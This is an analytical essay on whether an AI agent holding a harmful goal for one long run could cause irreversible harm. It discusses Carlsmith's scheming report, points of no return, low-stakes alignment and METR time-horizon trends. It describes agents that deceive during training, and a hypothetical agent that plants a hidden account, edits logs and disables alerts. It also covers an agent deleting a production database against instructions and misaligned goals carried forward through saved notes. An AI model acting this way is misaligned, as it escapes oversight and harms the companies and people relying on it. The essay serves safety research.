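# Long-running AI agents and irreversible harm within a single episode

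## What do a single run and irreversible harm mean?

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, using software tools, without a person directing each step. The tasks they finish alone are getting longer. But writers on AI catastrophe often assume a system that holds one harmful goal across many separate conversations and jobs, and waits for a chance to act on it. Whether a shorter-lived goal could do comparable damage depends on how long the goal has to last and how soon the damage becomes permanent. Both questions need careful wording, because writers use "episode" and "loss of control" in several senses.

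### Agents, runs and contexts

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of "agent" and settled on a short one: a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is anything the model can ask other software to do, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a payment. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, finds the requests in that text, carries them out and adds the results to what the model sees next. This repeats until a stopping condition ends the loop. Willison deliberately leaves open who sets the goal, since it is often another model, as when one agent splits up a job and hands the pieces to others.

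A run is an agent's continuous work from the moment it receives a task to the moment it stops. The harness usually determines when a run starts and stops. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a schedule determines when the run starts, an objective specifies the result to pursue, a verifier tests whether that result is acceptable, and retry and stopping rules determine what happens next. An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can run at once with the same weights (the numbers set in training that store everything the model has learned), but each has its own context.

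The context is the text a model can see at one moment, and it shapes what the model does next. According to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, it includes the system instructions, tools, external data and message history. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) explains that tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning accumulate during a long run until the agent hits a hard limit on length. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the long text with a shorter summary that the agent continues from. Another is to start a new session, but Anthropic's engineers wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", so the agent needs some way to find out what happened earlier.

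A session in Anthropic's sense is therefore shorter than a run. If an agent summarises its work or leaves itself notes, then carries on with the same task, it is still in the same run, even though none of the original context may remain. A two-day run can span dozens of contexts.

### What counts as an episode

"Episode" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model acts, receives a score called a reward, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word.

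He uses "intuitive episode" to mean whatever natural-seeming unit the developers choose to score, such as a game for a chess program or a conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time over which training puts pressure on the model. Training does not penalise a model for ignoring the effects of its actions after that stretch. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can last six months at most, because no adjustment to the weights can respond to an event that has not happened yet. It may be much shorter.

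Carlsmith uses a small puzzle to show how the intuitive episode can be shorter than the incentivized one. Each day an agent can either take one point for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Within a single day, taking the point always earns one more point than giving, with a total of 11 rather than 10 if yesterday's agent gave and 1 rather than 0 if it did not. Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose experiments Carlsmith reports, tried versions of this on very simple agents. A standard training method called policy gradients produced agents that took the point, as one would expect if training exerted no pressure beyond the day. Q-learning, another method, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time.

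This happens because Q-learning keeps something like a running average of what each action has earned. An agent that is often generous often starts its day with ten points from the day before, and the average credits those points to generosity. The algorithm therefore links days that the designers had declared separate. Developers can create the same kind of link by accident when they select among finished models. If they train 1,000 game-playing agents on 100 games each and keep whichever plays the last game best, they favour any agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last.

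Carlsmith posted this part of the report on the Alignment Forum, where one reader objected that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused and that some of his conclusions about the probability of longer-lasting goals do not follow from it. Carlsmith himself concedes that the concept is tricky to define precisely. Even so, a developer who wants to know how far ahead training pushes a model to plan has to examine the training process and cannot rely on the label "episode."

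The length of the episode also doesn't determine how far ahead a model's learned goal extends. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes may learn "get coins in the next ten minutes" or "get coins over all time", and both can earn the same reward. A goal about results after the episode ends is a beyond-episode goal. A model that wants reward for the current episode and nothing later is an on-episode reward seeker. A model may also learn its limits in units such as clicks, keystrokes or words produced, and Carlsmith points out that these need not track calendar time. A hundred clicks might take four minutes in a simulated training environment and a week in an office where the agent waits for people to answer its emails.

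People often use "episode" loosely to mean a run. This causes no problems unless the two differ in length, as when a developer trains a model on ten-minute exercises and then gives it a two-day job.

### Scheming

Scheming means hiding misaligned aims during training or testing in order to gain power later. A misaligned aim is one that the developers did not intend and would not want. Carlsmith's version has three prerequisites. The model must understand that it is a model in training and what training rewards; it must have a beyond-episode goal; and it must conclude that scoring well now will give it, or other AI systems, the power to achieve that goal later. When he says a model has a goal, he means that its behaviour is well understood as making and carrying out plans toward an objective, based on a model of the world. His report assumes that this description fits, and he says the assumption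 is not innocent.

A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), which Carlsmith reprints, shows why the goal has to extend beyond one episode. Training rewards a robot for going to location A, but the robot has somehow acquired the goal of reaching location B. It will go through two training episodes and then three deployment episodes, in which nobody adjusts its weights. If it heads for B during training, the training algorithm will modify it until it heads for A. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B three times. Going to A first makes sense only if the robot already cares, in the first episode, about reaching B in the last three. A robot that cared only about the current episode would go straight to B.

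The same reasoning applies to an AI takeover. Suppose that no takeover could succeed for at least six months and that the episode is shorter than that. An on-episode reward seeker then has no incentive to help prepare one, and would even have reason to expose other AI systems that were preparing one if doing so earned reward. A schemer would have strong reason to help and keep quiet. Because training consists of a vast number of separate episodes, and a schemer would lose reward whenever it acted on its hidden aim, it has to keep concealing that aim in each new context. Most accounts of scheming therefore assume a goal that persists from run to run. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for goal-directed, somewhat-better-than-human models that developers train with ordinary methods on varied long tasks, and he described the figure as a gut estimate. He also stressed that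 models with no beyond-episode goal can act much like schemers, especially when episodes are long.

### Consistency within a run and across runs

Suppose a company asks a coding agent on Monday morning to tidy up its payment software. An hour in, the agent finds an administrator's password and plans to give itself permanent access to the company's servers. It creates a hidden account, edits the log that would have recorded this, switches off an alert, and finishes the tidying to avoid suspicion. This takes seven hours, and every step serves the plan. On Tuesday the company starts the same model on the same kind of job. The new run has no record of the plan. The agent finds the hidden account, flags it as suspicious and recommends deleting it.

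Monday's agent was consistent within a run because it pursued the same goal from the time it formed the plan until it stopped. The model was not consistent across runs, which would require separate runs to pursue the same goal without anybody telling them to. An agent can have either kind of consistency without the other. Within a run, the plan can stay in the context, where the model sees it at every step. Between runs the context is gone, so a shared goal has to come from the weights, identical instructions, or something an earlier run left behind, such as a file of notes. A model might also start the same illicit project in every run but lose track of it after twenty minutes each time, which would make it consistent across runs and harmless in all of them.

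### Irreversible harm and the point of no return

Irreversible harm is damage that nobody can undo at any realistic cost. The definition includes cost because much damage can be repaired in principle. For example, a firm that loses its customer database could rebuild it by interviewing every customer, but no firm would do so. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the agent no longer prevents the harm. It often comes before anyone is hurt, such as when an agent has emailed a stolen file but the recipient has not yet opened it.

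The closest concept to these ideas in the literature is "persistence", from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), an Apollo Research study. The study rates scenarios in which people lose control of AI by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Persistence includes both the difficulty of keeping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and the difficulty of interrupting the process it has already started. The point of no return comes when stopping the agent no longer helps, because the process would continue without it and nobody can stop that process in time.

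Their image for interruption is a row of falling dominoes that somebody stops halfway without standing the fallen ones back up. Irreversibility concerns whether the fallen ones can be stood up again, which is a separate question from whether the cascade can be stopped. Deleting the only copy of an archive takes a second and leaves no process to interrupt, but the loss is permanent. A regional blackout may take engineers days to end, yet it may leave little permanent damage once the power returns, apart from any deaths it caused.

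Stix and colleagues sort outcomes into three degrees. Deviation is harm that people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example. They separate deviation from the other two at about $1.4 billion, a billion-dollar threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. They drew 40 scenarios from the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Even the lowest is about twenty times the threshold, and the study offers little on the harm that one agent might do to one company. It also uses the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so its chart cannot show a loss as both small and permanent.

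Control and damage also need separate treatment because there is no agreed definition of losing control. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, reserves it for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is enough that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real event in which a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this event, but the expert review's does not, because people easily regained control. Whether they can also recover the data in such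 a case depends on the backups.

Sorting harms by what people lose gives six classes.

| Class | Irreversible when | Typical point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | no usable copy survives | the deletion of the last copy |
| Released information | an outsider holds a copy | the first download that nobody can trace or recall |
| Lost money | no bank, court or insurer can recover it | the moment the payment becomes final |
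| Damaged networks or infrastructure | repair costs more than anyone can pay, or comes too late to matter | the moment the damage spreads or continues without the agent |
| Deaths | always | the moment the cause no longer depends on the agent and nobody can block it |
| Lasting loss of human control | people can no longer stop, correct or replace the AI systems | the loss of the last working means of doing so |

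Loss of control, the last class, is the hardest to tie to a particular moment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a distinction from the International AI Safety Report between active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or because they trust the systems' judgement. The passive kind may have no identifiable point of no return, and stopping any one agent would hardly affect it. *Signals in the Noise* says it can accumulate through drift and dependency, without a discrete event.

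Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on who suffers it. A firm that loses its only customer records may close for good, while its customers move to a competitor within the month. Stolen money is gone for the victim, but within society it has changed hands. An agent can also cause society a permanent loss that barely affects the company running it, for instance by publishing a workable method for making a dangerous pathogen. The $1.4 billion line only roughly separates harm to one party from harm to society, because it measures the size of a loss. A very large company could recover from a loss that size, whereas the pathogen method might cause no financial loss for years. Deaths are irreversible at every level, though a society can survive many of them. Only extinction or a lasting loss of control over AI systems generally would leave nobody able to rebuild.

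The question is whether an agent that keeps the same goal throughout one run, but has that goal in no other run, could cause serious, irreversible harm before anyone stops it.

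## Why might one long run be enough?

One run is enough if everything the harm requires fits inside it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some irreversible harms take a limited amount of work and time, from the first step to the point of no return.
2. Agents' runs are becoming longer than that.
3. An agent can hold one goal for the length of such a run.
4. Nobody stops the run before the point of no return.
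5. Therefore consistency across runs is not necessary for those harms.

Premise 1 depends on how much time and how many actions it takes to cause irreversible harm. Premise 2 depends on how long AI agents can work on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found that the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time was doubling every 207 days. Premise 3 depends on whether agents keep the same goal throughout a long run, and it raises the question of whether an ordinary assigned task can supply that goal, so that the model needs none of its own. Premise 4 depends on whether people can stop a run before the harm is irreversible. The conclusion covers only "those harms", which leaves open which harms still need a goal held across many runs.

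Premises 2 and 3 may be stricter than necessary. Running many instances on one task might replace consistency over time, because a hundred of them could finish in an hour what would take one instance days. A short run might also start harm that spreads after the run ends. In either case, no single agent would have to hold a goal for long.

The premises have to be true of the same harm and the same run. A company might let agents work for a week on its documentation, where they can break very little, and have a person watch the ten-minute runs that can move money. Some of its runs would be long, some unwatched and some able to do permanent damage, but no run would be all three.

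METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, but an agent may need much less or much more clock time for the same task. The amount of work a harm requires mostly determines whether it fits into a run, but the people watching need clock time to notice, decide and step in. An agent that did ten hours of human work in forty minutes would make premise 4 easier to satisfy without having a longer time horizon.

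### Carlsmith on long episodes

Carlsmith made an early version of this argument as a caveat in *Scheming AIs*. He wrote that the short time horizon of an on-episode reward seeker's goal is less reassuring as episodes get longer, and that developers who want agents to do long tasks may well train them on very long episodes.

Carlsmith gives the example of an episode that lasts a calendar month, so that training adjusts a model's weights according to the consequences of its actions a full month later. He points out that a model that wants reward only for that episode then has a reason to support a bid for control of the reward process, as long as the bid succeeds within the month. It also has a reason to hide its intentions until the bid is ready, if people would otherwise discover them and shut it down or modify it. Over a month, this can closely resemble the long-range planning of a schemer.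 Carlsmith calls such systems non-schemers with schemer-like traits.

Carlsmith also argues that training on month-long episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after that month. Training would penalise a model that gave up reward this month for something next year, though not one that deliberately scored well to protect its later plans. He says this applies equally to episodes of five minutes or a year. Longer episodes therefore widen the range of things a short-lived goal can motivate, but they don't by themselves produce a goal that outlives the episode.

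He does suspect that long episodes make such a goal somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a trained model's goals may be a messy bundle of habits, beliefs and patterns of attention, rather than a neat objective attached to a general planner. If so, long episodes would build up more of the habits that scheming would use, such as thinking about distant consequences and predicting them well. He also has what he calls a very hazy intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model trained to care about the next year is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes.

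A goal may also be less limited than it looks. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares about the reward for one piece of work in the sense that it wants a number in a database never to change. The work takes an hour, but the model would have a reason to keep control of the database for as long as it could.

None of this weakens premises 1 to 4, which do not require a goal that extends past the run, but it does restrict which harms an agent would choose. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists conditions for an AI system to seek power in dangerous ways. Two of them are that it behaves coherently enough to carry out its plan, and that it cares about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle benefit from breaking into other computers for extra processing power,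 but it may not have time. Carlsmith expects many of the most problematic kinds of power-seeking to need a fair amount of patience.

An agent whose goal ends with the run may have time to cause a harm but no reason to, because the benefit would come after the run. Suppose an agent wants its report to pass inspection at five o'clock. It has a reason to delete the only records that would expose an error in the report, because it benefits before five. It has no reason to steal a copy of its own weights for use next year, even if the theft would take only ten minutes. A run-limited goal can lead to irreversible harm either because the harm helps the agent before the run ends or as a side effect, as when an agent short of disk space deletes an archive without checking for another copy. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) treats on-episode reward seekers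 as probably easier to control, but it describes two ways they could still take over, one of which is within the episode.

An agent used for long runs also need not have been trained on long episodes. Carlsmith notes that nobody can train a model on many year-long attempts to raise a company's profits. Developers might instead reward short stretches of work that look promising to them, or build agents that take their goals from a user's instructions. Whether an agent's goal then lasts through a much longer run depends on how its behaviour generalises beyond the lengths it was trained on.

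### Why retraining may come too late

People often take comfort in the idea that developers can see AI systems misbehave and train the misbehaviour away. *Low-stakes alignment*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains when this works. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If AI systems in such a situation try to seize resources, retraining on new data changes their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

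Christiano also states this mathematically. Let ρ be the most harm any one decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before training on the results can take effect. The system can therefore do about ρk of harm before retraining helps. He wants its total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-aligned system, to be at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision then shrinks as T grows, because √T grows more slowly than T. But he notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

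An agent that passes a point of no return within one run breaks that condition. Unless developers can retrain the model while it is working, all the actions in the run, possibly thousands, fall within k, and a bad pattern in step 40 is still there in step 4,000. Christiano assumed low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem and left catastrophes for later. He did not claim that the real world is low-stakes. He also thought a low-stakes world could be dangerous, since a situation can deteriorate through many small changes that people do not understand, without any single run being decisive.

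### A calculation with assumed numbers

A rough calculation shows how much the difference between one long run and several short ones could matter. Every number in it is an assumption, and it ignores the chance that someone stops the run.

Suppose agents work on 20,000 projects, and in each project an agent could do some irreversible harm that takes as much work as five ordinary runs. Let q = 0.001 be the chance that an agent adopts a harmful goal during a run, and let s be the chance that an agent with such a goal keeps it until the harm is complete.

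| How agents do the work | Calculation | Expected harmful completions |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent runs, which must all take up the goal | 20,000 × 0.001⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One long run, with s = 0.5 | 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Five runs, each handing its goal to the next with chance 0.5 | 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.5⁴ | 1.25 |

In every row, about 20 of the 20,000 projects begin with a harmful goal. With one long run, half of those 20 continue to the end. With five independent runs, the other four runs have to arrive at the same goal by coincidence, so we would expect a single completed harm only if we repeated all 20,000 projects about 50 billion times. Runs linked by hand-overs fall in between, because the goal has to be passed on four times.

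One formula covers all three cases. Let r be the chance that the next fifth of the work serves the harmful goal, given that the previous fifth did. Five pieces of work have four joins, so the expected number of completed harms is 20,000 × q × r⁴. For independent runs, r is q. For hand-overs it is 0.5. For the long run it is about 0.84, since 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5. The expected number passes one when r reaches about 0.47, whether the joins fall inside one run or between several. A long run matters because it makes a high r easy to get. The goal stays in the context, or in the agent's summary of it, and nobody has to arrange a transfer.

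The two results also depend very differently on q, which nobody has measured. If developers made harmful goals ten times rarer, the figure for the long run would fall from 10 to 1, while that for five independent runs would fall by a factor of 100,000. If q were one in a million, the expected number of completions from the long run would be 0.01 across all 20,000 projects. Anyone who thinks q is that low can accept the argument and still not worry much, at least until there are millions of such projects.

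### Runs of one model are not independent

The tiny figure in the first row comes almost entirely from assuming that runs are independent, but real runs of one model are not. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about METR's data, in which each model attempts the same task several times. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

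That evidence is about success at tasks and doesn't measure how often runs share a harmful goal, but the same mechanism could apply to harmful goals. Suppose one project in a thousand contains something, such as an unprotected password beside an impossible deadline, that always leads this model to take up the harmful goal. The average q is still 0.001, but now all five runs take up the goal in 20 of 20,000 projects. Or suppose one project in 500 gives each run an even chance of taking up the goal. The average is again 0.001, and the expected number of projects in which all five runs take it up is 40 × 0.5⁵, or 1.25. The figure for one long run is 10 in both cases, because it depends only on the average. So the advantage of a long run over several short ones may be a factor of 500 billion, a factor of eight, or nothing, depending on why runs take up harmful goals.

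If each run has to build on the last, later runs need a record of what is already in place as well as the same goal. Without that record, five agents that each want permanent access to a company's servers might each create a hidden account and get no further than the first.

Agents can leave such a record themselves. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a harmful goal passes from one session to the next, using 20 scenarios and 11 models. The first agent had a system prompt that made it misaligned, but it could not act on its aim. A second agent, with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, then started with the first agent's saved notes and had the means to act. The second agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal outright, and in 18% when that prompt described only what the first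 agent valued. With the memory tool removed, agents wrote the goal into ordinary files, and 11% of runs still ended in the harmful action.

Replacing the assumed 0.5 with these rates gives about 2.3, 0.02 and 0.003 expected completions. All three probably overestimate ordinary behaviour, since the researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced the harmful behaviour. But multiplying the rate four times may underestimate the goal's chances, because a saved note can reach every later session without being passed on again. In a separate test, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions after the note. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the harmful action stayed almost as frequent as the researchers could have made it by planting the note themselves. In two of the other three, the agent in a later session recognised the note as hostile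 or suspect.

Das and colleagues also ran the same sessions without the misaligned prompt, and no agent pursued the harmful goal. That is reassuring about q but does not show that it is zero. If each of the 200 combinations of scenario and fully tested model had eight such control runs, there were about 1,600 in total, and a tendency that appears in one run in a thousand would still have about a one-in-five chance of never appearing.

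### A long run may behave like a chain of short ones

The second row treats s as a fixed number, but it probably falls as the run gets longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents may fail more often at longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of finishing a sixteen-hour one. On METR's tasks, this rule fitted about as well as the curve METR had used. It predicted that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then available, was a quarter.

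If goals decay in the same way, an s of 0.5 over five runs' worth of work becomes 0.25 over ten and about 0.06 over twenty. The 10 expected completions fall to 5 and then to 1.25. A long run would still produce far more expected completions than independent short ones, but the harms that take the most work would be much less likely than the quick ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 attempts at tasks of different lengths, gives some support to this pattern of decay. Success fell by a steady proportion with each added step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest it dropped abruptly, with strong models nearly perfect up to a critical length and failing beyond it. A goal that behaved like that would probably last long enough for a quick harm but not for a slow one.

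Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes him concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", which would make long runs more dependable than squaring suggests. Zhao objects that the curves can't show this because they pool many tasks. Even if each task had a constant failure rate, differences between tasks would make the pooled rate appear to decline, because the difficult tasks fail early and the easy ones are left.

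Runs could differ in the same way in how long they keep a harmful goal. Suppose half of the runs with such a goal never lose it, and the other half have an even chance of losing it in each fifth of the work. About 52% still hold the goal at the end. For a run twice as long, squaring 52% gives 27%, but about 50% would still hold the goal, because almost all the runs that were going to lose it have already done so. Knowing s at one length therefore helps little in predicting s at another unless one also knows whether the runs differ. Zhao shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, the results are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the second release, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human times.

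All these curves show whether an agent finished its assigned task. An agent can fail by making a mistake while still pursuing its original goal, so the curves are at best an indirect guide to s. Direct measurements of goal drift are better evidence.

The calculation counts every run that keeps its harmful goal as a completed harm, but the agent may try and fail. If the harm takes as much work as tasks the agent completes only half the time, the 10 expected completions from one long run become 5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, so an agent may be able to run long enough to do a harm well before it can do so reliably.

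## How long can AI agents work on their own?

Premise 2 is that agents' runs are becoming longer than some harms take to occur. The usual evidence for it is METR's time horizons, which measure how long tasks take humans, not how long agents run.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a clear criterion of success that a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two.) An agent then attempts each task six times without help, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of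 success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time, p is the chance of success, α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how fast the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8.

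Two points are enough to draw the curve of success rate against task length. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and the technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is 16 / (16 + t). It would then finish 94% of one-hour tasks, 29% of 40-hour tasks and, if the curve holds that far out, about 9% of tasks that take a person a working month. An agent will therefore sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon.

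The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI, and that there are no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The objection matters a great deal to a company deciding whether an agent can replace an engineer, but less for irreversible harm, where one success in many runs may be enough, although a failed attempt could alert somebody.

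A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

The human times are also less reliable than they seem, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. METR also thinks an experienced employee would probably need less time than it lists, because its contractors start each task without background knowledge. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours.

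### Human time, clock time and actions

The length of an agent's task can mean the time a person would need, the time the agent takes, or the number of actions (such as commands or web requests) the agent takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and they look up less information.

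Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon works four times as fast as a person and takes 40 seconds over each action. It gets two jobs, with these invented figures:

| Job | Human working time | Agent's elapsed time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a complicated program | 16 hours | 4 hours | 360 |
| Checking a server every ten minutes for a week | 1 minute per check | 168 hours | 1,008 |

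If the agent starts debugging at eight in the morning, it has a 50% chance of succeeding, and when it succeeds it finishes by noon. The server job keeps it running for a week, but METR would not call that a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. The week of checks is therefore a one-minute task, within the horizon of models from 2023. But even if the agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each check right, it has about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake during the week.

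To cause a harm made up of many separable steps, such as copying a thousand files to an outside server, an agent needs a time horizon much shorter than the total hours of work involved. If each step depends on what the agent learned from the previous one, it needs a horizon close to the full length of the work.

### From minutes to a working week

The series below covers less than four years, and most of it comes from METR's January 2026 table and Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

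| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

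METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the January figures, so some of those figures are slightly off. Lee, writing in April, reports a figure of three hours for GPT-5.

The recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee explains that METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper bound. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* places the Mythos Preview result at the upper edge of the benchmark's range, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

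The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89, even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

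Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models from METR's data on the 228 tasks. METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need for it. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of this relationship, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 of their measures.

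This mostly affects the early part of the series, since the estimates that changed most were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's estimates.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker where the work needed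 judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and third-hand, with no success rate or confidence interval, so "about a week" is a rough estimate.

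### Extrapolating to a working month

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time to get from one horizon to another is

t = d × log₂(H₂ / H₁)

where d is the doubling time, H₁ the current horizon and H₂ the target. On the reported November figures, the 40-hour week has already arrived. A working month is 167 hours, which is 2.06 doublings from 40, and at 3.6 months each that takes 7.4 months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the month arrives around April 2027.

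Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours gives a similar date. The week comes 4.8 months later and the month 12.2 months later. Counted from May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, that is late September 2026 and May 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3.6 months presumably comes partly from these same models. Other doubling times that METR has published would change the answer:

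| Doubling time | From 16 to 40 hours | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024, January 2026 estimate) | 3.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | 4.8 months | 7.4 months |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 8.5 months | 13.3 months |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software business, extends METR's trend to the same two targets and likewise presents its dates cautiously, as "an extrapolation if the fitted trend continues". It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, whereas the calculation from 40 hours starts from a model above that limit.

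If Astra's horizon is really 20 hours, a one-month horizon arrives one doubling, or 3.6 months, later. A change in the doubling rate is harder to allow for, and there is some evidence of one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, and called that figure very uncertain.

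Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. If doubling times did halve from 3.6 months to 1.8, agents would reach the working month less than four months after Astra's release, but the 3.6-month figure may already reflect some of the acceleration.

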